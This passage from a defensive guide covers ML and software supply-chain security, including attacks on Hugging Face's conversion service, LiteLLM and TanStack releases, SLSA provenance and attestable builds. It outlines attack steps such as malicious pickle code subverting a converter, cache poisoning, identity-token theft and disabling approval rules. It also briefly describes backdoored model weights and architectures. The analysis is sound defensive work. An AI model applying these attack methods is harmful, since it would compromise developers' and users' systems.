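The service had to load each pickle to convert it, and it did not use weights-only loading. Dahlgren and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that the conversion script could run an attacker's code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the script. That helped people who ran the script themselves, but the web service used the same code to open strangers' files automatically.

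HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, describes an attack on the conversion service. The researchers first ran a copy of the service on their own machine and gave it an image-recognition model with an added instruction to print "hi". The message appeared, but the conversion failed because the original and converted files differed in size by more than 1 per cent.

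The model's code ran inside the converter, so it could also change the converter. The researchers made a second model that replaced the size check with an unrelated function, and Hugging Face's live service converted the model. They then confirmed that a model could send a web request from the service to an outside server.

The converter also held SFconvertbot's access token. With the token and an open network connection, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site under the official account's name. The researchers did not take the token. They built a similar application and found that their changes to it remained after they refreshed the page. They concluded that an attacker could alter every model that later users converted, though they tested this only on their own application.

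SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and some Google and Microsoft repositories had accepted its changes. HiddenLayer checked a popular Google model and saw no sign of tampering, but could not rule out earlier attacks on the service.

HiddenLayer thought Hugging Face itself faced little of the risk because the service ran in a container. But the container held a valuable token, could contact the internet and apparently kept running between conversions. Each weakness has a straightforward remedy. A separate program can hold the token and upload the result, the converter can work offline once it has the file, and each conversion can run in a fresh environment.

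Even in a fresh environment, malicious code in a pickle file can control the weights produced when that file is converted. The output may be a valid safetensors file with contents quite different from the model the user wanted to convert. The fresh environment does prevent the code from altering anyone else's model.

### A quarantine for models and datasets

The email company can combine these measures in a quarantine. Each stage depends on different assumptions:

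1. Download the files into a fresh microVM with no credentials and no route into the company's network. This assumes that the microVM's boundary holds and that the download tool only copies files. If the tool also loads the model, it may run hostile code before the checks begin.
2. Compare each file's hash with a value obtained separately from the publisher, and check the signature if there is one. This assumes that the publisher was honest and that nobody stole its signing key.
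3. Scan the files and reject any that the scanner flags or cannot read. This assumes that an attack resembles something the scanner knows.
4. Convert the model to safetensors and the dataset to a plain table, in another fresh microVM with no network access. This assumes that the boundary holds even if the conversion runs hostile code.
5. Test the converted files in a third environment. This assumes that a bad model or dataset will show its faults in the tests the company thought to run.
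6. Copy the approved files to a permanent store under names based on their hashes. This assumes that only the copying program can write to the store and that it never loads the files.

As with packages, the second stage cannot catch a file that was malicious from the start. Checking hashes is still particularly useful for datasets that are lists of web links. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could buy an expired web address from such a list and replace the data there. If the list includes a hash for each file, the replacement will not match the listed hash.

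Hashing a large model can take a while because the usual method processes the file from beginning to end. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 19 minutes. Their system splits the data into blocks, hashes many of them at once on a GPU and combines the results, which made it up to 269 times as fast as the usual method. The usual method is fast enough for the email company, which needs to check a downloaded model only once before converting it.

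Conversion changes the file, so the publisher's hash and signature no longer match. The company should record the hashes of both the original and the converted file, and sign the converted one. It should quarantine or delete the original pickle file, because a build that still has access to it may load it by mistake.

The tests in the fifth stage should confirm that the tensors have the expected names and shapes, and check for infinite or undefined values, which the safetensors library does not reject. Then the company can measure the model's accuracy on emails it has labelled itself. Testing has to come after conversion because a malicious pickle file may change the weights while the converter runs.

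In the last stage, the copying program should collect the files from quarantine, so that the quarantined machines never need permission to write to the store. Builds can then request a file by its hash and verify that they received the right one, a check that a build cache does not offer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends a registry of approved model versions, with fresh tests for every new version.

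Custom code can't be converted. If a model needs it, the company should review the code, pin its exact version and run it only in environments where it could do little harm. It is often easier to choose a model that a well-known library already supports.

### What a clean scan and a safe format establish

A clean scan shows only that the file matched none of the threats the scanner checks for. A valid safetensors file gives a stronger guarantee, because loading it runs no code from the file unless the library has a flaw. Neither shows that the model behaves well. The weights may contain a backdoor that makes the model classify any complaint containing a certain phrase as an order, and a harmless-looking table of emails may contain examples written to train a model to do the same.

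A backdoor can also be part of the model's structure. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which a hidden branch in a model's computation still worked 96.2 per cent of the time after complete retraining. Formats that store the computation, such as ONNX and SavedModel, can carry such a branch. A safetensors file can't, because it contains only weights, but the code that runs those weights can.

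## Keeping credentials out of the build, and what signed build records prove

A build that uses only approved packages and converted model files still needs credentials for outside systems. The email company's training job needs one to read customers' emails from private storage, and its upload job needs one to publish the finished image. Isolation does not stop hostile code inside a build from using the credentials that build holds.

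### How a well-confined build can still do harm

Suppose the company runs its whole release in one fresh microVM and puts the upload token in an environment variable. A malicious package can read that variable with a single line of Python, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. The token still works after the platform destroys the machine. The package may not have to send the token anywhere, because the machine must be able to reach the registry to publish the image. The package can use that connection to publish its own version from inside the build, and an allow-list won't block it because the registry is on the list.

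*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) describes an attack in which malware collected the environment variables of every process it could read, SSH keys, cloud credential files, Hugging Face tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. The malware also requested the machine's own credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. Even if a developer gives a job no keys, the job may therefore still be able to get powerful credentials from the machine it runs on, as Wiz found at Hugging Face in 2024.

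What a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on its permissions. The training job needs to read one folder of emails and add checkpoints to another, so its credential should permit only that. If the company reuses a general cloud key, malware in the training job can delete the backups or rent machines at the company's expense. Narrow permissions can't protect the emails, because the job has to read them. Only limits on outgoing connections can stop malware from sending them out.

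A publishing token needs the most care because a single hostile build with access to it can put hostile code on the machines of everyone who installs the product.

### Stored secrets, identity tokens and signing outside the build

The oldest way to let a build job publish a package is to give it a long-lived secret. Someone creates a token on PyPI and saves it in the build platform's secret store, and the platform copies it into each job configured to use it. The token works from any computer until somebody revokes it. The Ultralytics attacker used such a token to publish the second pair of malicious releases.

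A short-lived identity token removes the need for a stored secret. When a job starts to publish, it requests from the platform a signed statement of its repository, branch and workflow, which is GitHub's name for the file that defines an automated job. The job sends this statement to the package index, which checks the platform's signature, compares the details with a rule set by the project's owners, and grants upload permission that lasts a few minutes. PyPI and npm call this trusted publishing, and it uses the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. A thief who copies the token has very little time to use it. But the index cannot identify which code inside the job made the request, so malware in the right job can get a token as easily as the real upload tool.

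The platform can also sign for the build, so that build steps never handle the key. The control plane keeps the key, computes the hash of the finished artifact and signs a record of how the build ran. This protects the record but not the upload, because some job still needs permission to publish.

| Arrangement | What hostile code in the build can take | How long the theft is useful | What remains possible |
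|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived secret | The token itself | Until someone revokes it | Publishing from any computer |
| Short-lived identity token | A fresh token | Minutes, or as long as the job runs | Publishing during the job |
| Signing by the control plane | No signing key | Not applicable | Altering the artifact before the platform hashes it |

A company can combine these arrangements by publishing with an identity token and having the control plane sign the record. It should then make sure that the job with permission to publish runs as little outside code as possible.

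### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 began with a stolen credential. The attack started five days before those releases with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account belonging to Trivy's developers on 19 March and used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, on GitHub and in Docker registries.

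The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automated jobs. A tag is a name that a project's owners can move from one piece of code to another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the moved tags pointed to the malicious release. So a job that requested an older, trusted version by its tag got the new malware. Identifying the component by the hash of its code would have kept the job on the old version.

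LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its automated jobs and, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, did not pin its version. PyPI's investigators concluded that the attackers used the compromised scanner to steal a PyPI API token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, stated only that the company believed the compromise came from Trivy and that a maintainer's PyPI account might have been involved.

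At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 within 13 minutes. Neither version went through LiteLLM's release process, and nobody had altered its public source code. LiteLLM said the packages were available for about 40 minutes, although PyPI's download figures cover a period almost four times as long. The malware sent what it stole to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

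No boundary around a build failed in this attack. There was good reason to run the scanner and let it read LiteLLM's code, but no reason to give it access to a publishing token. Security tools are easy to overlook as a risk because teams tend to give them wide access and run them on everything. The email company should treat its own model scanner as an outside program and deny it access to the upload token.

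LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week and rebuilt its release process. Dholakia lists the changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments, and releases had a separate repository, which made their credentials harder to reach. Trusted publishing replaced the long-lived token, so a hostile scanner like the one in March would no longer find a lasting token to steal. LiteLLM also signed its container images and prevented anyone from changing the image behind a published version number on Docker Hub.

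### What a build record contains and how to check it

Customers who installed the March releases had no easy way to tell that LiteLLM's release process had not produced them. Provenance is meant to make this easy to check. A typical provenance record includes the build platform, the source and its exact revision, the parameters, the build instructions and the hash of the finished artifact. It may also list the dependencies. At Level 2 and above, the platform signs the record.

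SLSA recommends separating the slow part of verification from the fast part. A security engineer first examines a build platform and decides up to which level to trust its signing key. After that, software can check every artifact from the platform automatically. A customer of the email company would check a new image as follows:

1. Compute the image's hash and compare it with the hash in the record.
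2. Confirm that the signature on the record comes from a platform the customer trusts.
3. Look up the level that the customer has assigned to that platform.
4. Compare the repository, branch, build instructions and parameters with the values the customer expects.

The last step is easy to leave out, but it matters because anyone can open an account on a public build platform, build a malicious image from their own repository and receive a genuinely signed, valid record for the wrong repository. Provenance therefore works well against impostor packages as long as somebody has written down which repository is the right one.

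A package index can run these checks when a publisher uploads a file, or an installer can run them when a customer downloads it. Few customers can check the records for several hundred dependencies themselves, so SLSA also defines a signed summary. One trusted party examines all the records for an artifact and publishes its verdict in the summary, and customers check only the summary.

A missing build record should count as a failure only when the project normally publishes one. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, so the lack of a record for version 1.82.7 would probably not have alerted anyone.

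### What SLSA means by forgery

SLSA defines the attacker's aim fairly exactly. Suppose a build with parameters P would produce an artifact with hash X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce one with hash Y:

build(P) = X and build(P′) = Y

The attacker wants a signed record that P produced Y.

For the email company, P might be running the release script on the main branch, which produces X, the untampered image. P′ might be running the same script on a branch where the attacker has added a backdoor, which produces Y. Customers would reject a record that listed the attacker's branch, but a record that listed the main branch beside the hash of Y would pass all four checks.

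An attacker can get such a record by stealing the platform's key and signing whatever they like. They can also start a genuine build with P and interfere while it runs, so that it produces Y. The platform then signs an accurate record that P went in and Y came out. SLSA treats this as forgery too, because P would have produced X without the interference. Level 3 is supposed to prevent both attacks.

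The definition leaves out some equally harmful attacks. If the company's own package list contains a malicious package, or an attacker changes the release script on the main branch, P itself produces a harmful image and the record is still true.

It also assumes that P determines X. A build that downloads the newest version of each package can produce different files on different days, and two training runs with identical settings may give slightly different weights. Nobody can then tell from an unfamiliar hash whether someone interfered. Rebuilding the artifact elsewhere tests for interference directly, but only where honest builds give the same result each time.

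### The TanStack releases of May 2026

An attack on TanStack's web development libraries in May 2026 produced many forged records. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, which summarises TanStack's investigation, the attacker copied one library's repository on 10 May, renamed the copy and proposed a harmless-looking change.

One of TanStack's automated jobs measured how the change would affect the size of the library. It used a GitHub setting called pull_request_target, which runs a job with the privileges of the main repository even when an outsider proposed the change. The job ran the attacker's code, which stored altered packages in the build cache under a key that the release job would later look up.

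The next day, TanStack's maintainers accepted unrelated changes, which started the release job. It restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code during the tests. The job had permission to request identity tokens, so the code searched the memory of GitHub's runner program, found a token and published to npm directly. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, the attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

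The release job's own publishing step did not publish the packages. The malware accidentally broke the tests and both runs failed, but by then the packages were already on npm.

The attacker also used the stolen identity to obtain signatures from Sigstore, a public service that lets a job sign files by proving its identity instead of using a stored key. The resulting records correctly named GitHub's hosted runner, TanStack's repository, the release workflow and the main branch. SLSA described them as indistinguishable from the records of legitimate packages. A customer who ran every check listed above would have accepted the malware.

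Short-lived credentials did not help much here, because the attacker needed only six minutes and did not have to steal a long-lived npm token. InfoQ notes that some developers now see risks as well as benefits in trusted publishing, since a compromised workflow can create publishing credentials for every package connected to its repository. Trusted publishing is still an improvement over long-lived tokens, because the attacker could publish only while a release job was running. With a token like the one from LiteLLM, they could have chosen when to publish, such as during a holiday weekend.

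The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials, looked up which other packages the victim could publish, and republished those with the malware added. It spread to more than 170 packages this way, including some from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. One of the two affected packages on PyPI was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for using Mistral's models. Its malicious code ran on import, as LiteLLM's incident reports explain.

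Outside researchers noticed the TanStack releases within about 20 minutes, before TanStack did. The project acknowledged that the attack could have lasted far longer if the malware had not broken the tests.

### Was the provenance really Level 3?

SLSA's maintainers said the TanStack packages' provenance had valid signatures but came from a platform that had reached only SLSA Level 2, although several reports had described it as Level 3. Level 2 requires only that provenance come from a hosted platform and carry an authenticated signature, and npm's built-in provenance does both. Anyone who relies on it has to trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3, the highest level in the specification, they rely on the platform to keep builds apart, and the maintainers argued that a platform that did so would have prevented this attack.

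The maintainers are right that the platform did not meet Level 3. That level forbids one build from planting entries in a cache that another build uses, which is how the attack worked. The rule was in the specification before the attack, and GitHub shared caches between these kinds of jobs by design, so anyone who compared the platform with the rule could have spotted the problem in advance. The maintainers were therefore not simply disowning a platform because it had failed.

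The maintainers' claim that Level 3 would have prevented the attack needs more care. They count three violations: the poisoned cache, influence on a later build, and access to the platform's secrets. The first two are one weakness, because the poisoned cache is what influenced the later build.

The violation involving secrets is less clear. The rule covers only the platform's own secrets, and the platform had issued the stolen token to the release job because TanStack's workflow requested permission to publish. The maintainers count it as a violation because the same identity could also obtain signatures.

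If a platform kept the signing identity out of reach but still shared the cache, the attacker's code would still run in the release job. It could no longer sign its own record, but it could alter the packages before the control plane hashed them, and the platform would then sign an accurate record of a corrupted build. Isolating the cache would therefore have provided most of the protection in this case.

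This matters for projects that want to reach Level 3 on GitHub, which they currently do by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains. SLSA's maintainers admit that this moves trust to whoever controls that workflow. The shared workflow keeps the signing step away from the project's code, but it doesn't make the cache safe if the build steps still restore files that a less trusted job could write. In June 2026, GitHub stopped jobs that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache, which closed the particular route that TanStack's attacker used.

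The maintainers concede other limits. SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe, and the attacker got in through an unsafe one. If that job had held publishing credentials, the attacker could have stolen them without touching the cache. A stricter policy on the build records would not have helped either, because the records named the expected repository and workflow.

They suggest watching for packages that appear while a release job is failing. Such an alert would have flagged the TanStack releases within minutes. Outside researchers found them in about 20 minutes, so the alert would have saved little time for such a popular project, but releases from a less closely watched project might go unnoticed for days.

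The reports' mistake is understandable. A record identifies the platform, but the verifier has to know which level that platform deserves. Many of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues recorded in 2025 were unsure how to interpret the levels, so an ordinary customer who reads "valid provenance" can hardly be expected to ask which level the platform deserves.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

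On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, even though the safeguards from March were in place. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal service that let AI agents propose code changes. The company quickly removed the file and listed the keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

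The service held a GitHub token so that the agents could submit their changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions. On 10 October an unidentified attacker used the master key to enter the service and copied the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub issues tokens of this type after a two-factor login, so the attacker did not have to pass the extra checks GitHub normally makes before sensitive changes.

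The attacker then moved to the build platform, adding temporary branches to internal repositories with workflows that sent out every secret available to automated jobs. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker added these branches between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and deleted the records of the runs minutes later. The stolen secrets included the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM had removed the long-lived PyPI token after March, but its builds could still access other long-lived credentials.

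Eleven days later, the attacker tried to change the release process to fetch code from a different repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules and made the change directly. The new source was "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

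The malicious package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and the container images a few minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and the last images were gone by 14:20. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that downloads include automated copies, so the number of infected machines is unknown.

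LiteLLM had locked its published image versions on Docker Hub against changes, but this only keeps old releases intact. Labels such as "latest" have to move with every release, and the attacker's release moved them to the malicious images.

The table compares the attack with the earlier ones.

| Attack | How the attacker published | Signature or record | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
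| LiteLLM, March | Uploaded directly with a stolen token | None from the release process | A rule that every release needs a build record |
| TanStack, May | Took an identity token inside a genuine release job | Valid, with the expected repository and workflow | An alert about packages from failed jobs |
| LiteLLM, October | Redirected the official release process to other code | Valid signature on the images | A comparison of the package with the public source |

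*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) makes the comparison in the last row. The files in the release's source archive matched a revision of LiteLLM's public code except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless. The fifth added one line configuring the packaging tool to include a folder named "cook". That folder contained the malware and was missing from the source archive.

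An automatic check would have needed some tuning to catch this. LiteLLM's legitimate releases contained the same four harmless edits, so a rule that required an exact match with the repository would have raised an alarm on every release, and people would soon have learned to ignore it. A project that wants this protection has to publish exactly what is in its repository, without edits during the release process.

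Level 3 would probably not have prevented the October attack, because the platform ran the instructions it was given after the attacker had changed them. In SLSA's terms, the build ran with P′. A build record would have revealed this if it listed the repository that supplied the code, but many records name only the repository that holds the release workflow, which in this case was LiteLLM's own.

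SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which record whether a change went through the required reviews. A customer who required this evidence for the release workflow could have rejected a change that the attacker forced through without approval, provided the system producing the evidence did not also accept the owner's token.

In November LiteLLM replaced its stored image-signing key with short-lived signing identities, so there is no longer a stored signing key to steal. This change would not have stopped the October release, because the release process signed it for the attacker.

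### Separating the build from the release

The email company can apply these lessons without much new equipment. Its build job should install the packages and assemble the image, but should not have permission to publish. The control plane then hashes the image and signs the record. A separate release job runs in its own fresh environment, checks the record against the expected repository and build instructions, then uploads the image with an identity token. The release job should not install packages or restore a cache, and should use a single upload tool that the company has pinned by hash.

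With this arrangement, malware in the build can still alter the image, but it can't publish under an arbitrary version number or release several products at once. The delay between the jobs also gives the company a chance to test the image.

A person should approve each release, preferably with a physical security key. The October attack shows the danger of letting the owner's account override everything, which a four-person company will be tempted to do. The owner can use an ordinary account for daily work and keep the powerful one for rare changes. No automated service should hold the owner's token.

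The company also needs a list of where its credentials are and a way to revoke them all quickly. LiteLLM knew in May that it had to revoke the exposed keys, and the attack succeeded because LiteLLM missed one. After October the company revoked every token for every internal system and supplier, which is much harder in a hurry than in a rehearsal.

### Signed records for models

The signed record for the email company's image covers the packaging job. Customers may care more about the weights inside, which came from a training job and a model that a stranger published. Several projects extend signing and provenance to models.

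The model signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry body that hosts SLSA, addresses the simplest problem. Its tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in one document and signs that document with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore. A customer can then detect a changed, missing or swapped file. The signature identifies who released the model but not how they made it. For example, the email company could sign a backdoored model that it had downloaded rather than trained.

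AIBoMGen is a prototype training platform designed to record how a model was made. It is named after the AI bill of materials, a list of the data, software and settings behind a model. The platform runs the training job itself, hashes the dataset and the resulting model, and signs the list, so the developer who wants the model trained never controls the record. SLSA separates a build from the control plane in the same way. AIBoMGen's creators report that the recording adds negligible time.

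This division requires AIBoMGen to restrict the code that users can supply, because an unrestricted training script might interfere with the recording or train on data missing from the record. Most research teams write their own training scripts and change them constantly, so they would find such limits hard to accept. A small company that tunes a standard model on labelled emails might hardly notice them.

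Atlas, a framework from researchers at Intel, links signed records from each stage of a model's life, from preparing the data to running the finished model. It adds evidence from security hardware about the software that ran at each stage, and enters the records in a public log so that nobody can replace one later without being noticed. A customer depends less on the developer's word, but has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

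All these records depend on hashing very large files, a problem Gan and Ghodsi addressed with Sentry. If a training run saved a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model every hour and waited 19 minutes for the usual method to hash it, the run would lose almost a third of its time. At Sentry's best measured speed, each wait would take about four seconds. A team can also hash checkpoints in the background, so slow hashing makes recording a model's provenance less convenient but need not prevent it.

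Gaps in the records are a bigger problem. The email company can record which base model it started from, identified by its hash, and which emails it used for tuning. But if the base model's publisher released only the weights, no record the company adds later can show what went into them.

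## Whom the user still has to trust: platform operators, cloud hosts and hardware

A signed build record is only as reliable as the platform that signs it. The email company's customers can verify the signature, but they can't tell whether someone at the platform or its cloud provider interfered with the build.

### What an ordinary hosted build relies on

Suppose the company trains its model on a hosted build platform that rents GPU machines from a cloud provider. Even if every package, dataset and model file is harmless, the new weights and their record still depend on several other parties.

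| Part of the system | Who controls it | What someone with that control could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build image | The platform's image team or an outside supplier | Put code into every build that starts from the image |
| Build agent and control plane | The platform's staff | Run steps that differ from the record, or sign a false record |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | The cloud provider's staff | Read or change the build's memory while it runs |
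| Server | Data-centre technicians | Attach equipment to the machine |
| Firmware | Chip and server makers | Load altered software before any check can run |
| Processor and GPU | Chip makers | Defeat every protection above |

The build agent is the program inside the build environment that takes instructions from the control plane and runs the job. The agent, the control plane and the tools inside the build together form the trusted computing base.

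Some of these risks are far more likely than others. Very few attackers could corrupt a processor's design, but anyone who steals an administrator's password can do whatever that administrator can.

The company could avoid the cloud provider by connecting its own GPU machine to the platform as a runner, but the build record would then guarantee little about that machine. Under SLSA, if the platform writes the record and only calls the runner to do some of the work, the requirements apply to the platform and not to the runner. A customer could therefore receive a Level 3 record for weights from a machine that nobody has assessed.

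### Contributors, maintainers and administrators

SLSA describes three kinds of attacker a build platform may face. A project contributor can start builds, run any code inside them, and build from an altered copy of the project's source. A project maintainer can also change the real source code and build settings, and start builds under the project's name. A platform administrator can run code on the platform itself, alter its network traffic, use the control plane's keys and log in to build environments remotely.

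Earlier attacks fit these profiles fairly well. The TanStack attacker started with only a contributor's powers, while the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release had at least a maintainer's. The SolarWinds attackers controlled the build server, which made them almost as powerful as administrators.

Level 3 has technical barriers against contributors, and against maintainers who try to tamper with a running build, but no equivalent barrier against administrators. In SLSA's example, a platform lets engineers log in to build machines to fix faults. An attacker with the same access could alter a build in progress, and the platform would still sign a normal record. Under SLSA, platforms should guard against this with measures such as audit logs and approval by two people, and customers should reject a platform's records unless they trust those measures.

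SLSA suggests that customers deciding whether to trust a platform ask how many employees have privileged access, what would detect or prevent abuse, and how often the platform replaces its keys. A platform can assess itself or hire an auditor. It should publish the evidence for a self-assessment, but it need not publish what it shows an auditor, so customers of an audited platform may see less evidence. SLSA has no levels yet for how well a company runs its platform, although it lists a "Platform Operations track" among possible additions.

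A four-person company is unlikely to get detailed answers from a large platform, so it will probably choose one based on its reputation and published audits.

### SLSA's draft levels for build environments

SLSA's *Build Environment track* is a draft set of levels that would replace some of this trust with checks. It covers the build image and the machine underneath, which users of the existing build levels have to assume are sound.

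| Draft level | What the platform checks | Attacker it excludes | Who remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A signed record of how someone made the build image | Anyone who alters the image on its way to the platform | The whole build platform and cloud provider |
| L2 | The environment's state after start-up, as the hypervisor measures it, and which job it receives | Anyone who tampers with start-up, including with stolen platform credentials | The control plane and the cloud provider |
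| L3 | The state of the environment and the hypervisor, as the hardware measures it | Malicious software or stolen administrator credentials at the cloud provider | The control plane, the chip maker and anyone with physical access |

At every level, customers also have to trust the build agent and the software in the image. Even at L3, they still have to trust the control plane, because it checks the measurements, supplies the build's inputs and may be able to log in to the machine. L3 would therefore protect the email company more fully from a rogue administrator at the cloud provider than from one at the build platform.

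SLSA's *Build Environment track* is not part of the current version, 1.2, and SLSA still describes its requirements as "subject to significant change". The older draft promises evidence at L3 that the environment stays intact for its whole lifetime. A proposed rewording promises only that the environment started from the expected image and runs on genuine hardware with suitable protections. It leaves hardware checks during the build to a possible fourth level. The narrower promise is more realistic, since a measurement at start-up can't reveal what a malicious package changes later.

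The proposed rewording also strongly recommends hardware that encrypts a build's memory, but it would allow a TPM, a chip that stores and signs measurements without encrypting that memory. With only a TPM, someone who took over the hypervisor after start-up could still read and change the build's memory, so two platforms at L3 could offer quite different protection.

### How a machine can show what it is running

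A measurement is a hash of the software a machine loads. In measured boot, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. The machine adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If an attacker alters the kernel, its hash changes and so does the final value. The altered kernel can't restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input that hashes to it. Measured boot only records what happened, so the altered kernel still runs unless something else stops it.

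A confidential virtual machine adds protection from the host. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains that current AMD and Intel processors encrypt such a machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. The processor also measures the machine's initial software and detects changes the host makes to protected memory. The host can still pause the machine or switch it off.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check all this. Before the email company sends its customers' emails to a rented machine, it could proceed as follows:

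1. The company sends the machine a new random number.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the number, the start-up measurement and the firmware version.
3. The company verifies the signature through certificates that lead back to the chip maker. It also checks that the number matches, which rules out an old report, and that the firmware has the latest fixes.
4. The company compares the measurement with the value it expects for the image.
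5. If everything matches, the company sends the key to the emails over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the company has to know what value to expect. If it asks the platform, it is trusting the party it wanted to check. Lilly (2026) argues in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* that a measurement is only meaningful if outsiders can rebuild the same software from published source and get the same hash.

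The report can cover the result of a build as well. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a record with three parts:

d = (hash of the source code, hash of the build configuration, measurement of the artifact)

The hardware signs H(d) as part of its report, so changing any part of the record would break the match. The company can publish d without publishing the code. An auditor could then read the code privately, and customers could confirm that the image they received came from the version the auditor had read.

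### Attestable builds

Attestation covers the software a machine loads at start-up, but a build then runs several hundred packages that nobody measured. A malicious package could take over the program that records the build and get the hardware to sign a false record. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing a sandbox inside the protected machine.

Each build gets a fresh machine, which starts from a public image. A small program called the Enclave Client sets up the sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions. Before any of that code runs, the sandbox sends the code's hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts only one such hash per build. The sandbox then runs the build and reports the hash of the finished artifact. The hardware signs both hashes together with the start-up measurement, and a public log stores the result.

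A hostile build can report a false hash for its artifact, but customers will notice that the hash doesn't match the file they received. The build can't change the source hash without breaking out of the sandbox.

The researchers also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It found attacks when users skipped the checks but none when they carried them out. This result depends on the assumption that the hardware and the public log are trustworthy, and it covers the protocol's design, not bugs in the sandbox.

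The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for protected machines, and works with GitHub's automated jobs. A project usually has to change fewer than ten lines of its workflow. The researchers built 11 projects without altering their source code, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, xz and five Debian packages that still gave different results when rebuilt.

The table shows some of the build times in minutes, without the time needed to start the machine.

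| Project | Container on an ordinary host | Container in a protected machine | gVisor in a protected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Clang | 54 | 63 | 79 |
| All 11 projects | 82 | 94 | 134 |

Starting a protected machine added about 42 seconds on average, but a platform can avoid most of this delay by starting machines before jobs arrive. The researchers think NeoVim built faster in the protected machine because that machine kept everything in memory.

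The headline 14 per cent increase in build time is for the version that uses an ordinary container. A build that escaped from the container could tamper with the Enclave Client, so this version relies on the kind of boundary that Copy Fail and the runc flaws broke. The gVisor version is safer against hostile packages, but it increased build time by 62 per cent.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attestable builds would have prevented the SolarWinds and xz attacks or made them easier to detect. Their argument is strong for SolarWinds, because an implant in the build image would have changed the measurement. It is weaker for xz, because attestation would only have forced the attacker to put the hidden script in the public repository.

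The choice of Nitro also means that users have to trust Amazon, which runs the cloud, wrote the hypervisor and controls the keys behind the attestation. A company that distrusts Amazon therefore gains little. Hugenroth and colleagues know of no successful attack on Nitro Enclaves, but acknowledge that this may be because researchers have less access to the hardware. They say the design would also work with AMD or Intel processors.

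Arko and Asad take that approach in Kettle, a build tool from their company, Confidential.ai. Its attestation keys trace back to AMD or Intel instead of the cloud provider, and anyone can rebuild its machine image to find the expected measurement. Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, which is a long-term goal, so a malicious package may be able to interfere with the program that records the build.

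Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, propose attesting the build's execution as well as the environment it starts in. This would give customers evidence about what happened after start-up, which a boot measurement can't provide.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Nitro Enclaves have no direct access to other devices, so the prototype would not suit a training job that needs a GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its H100 card in 2023. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google announced confidential machines with H100s for training and running models in May 2025.

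The GPU signs a report of its own identity and firmware, and software in the confidential virtual machine checks it. The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt the data they exchange, so the cloud provider's hypervisor can pass the data along but can't read it. The GPU also blocks the host from reading its memory.

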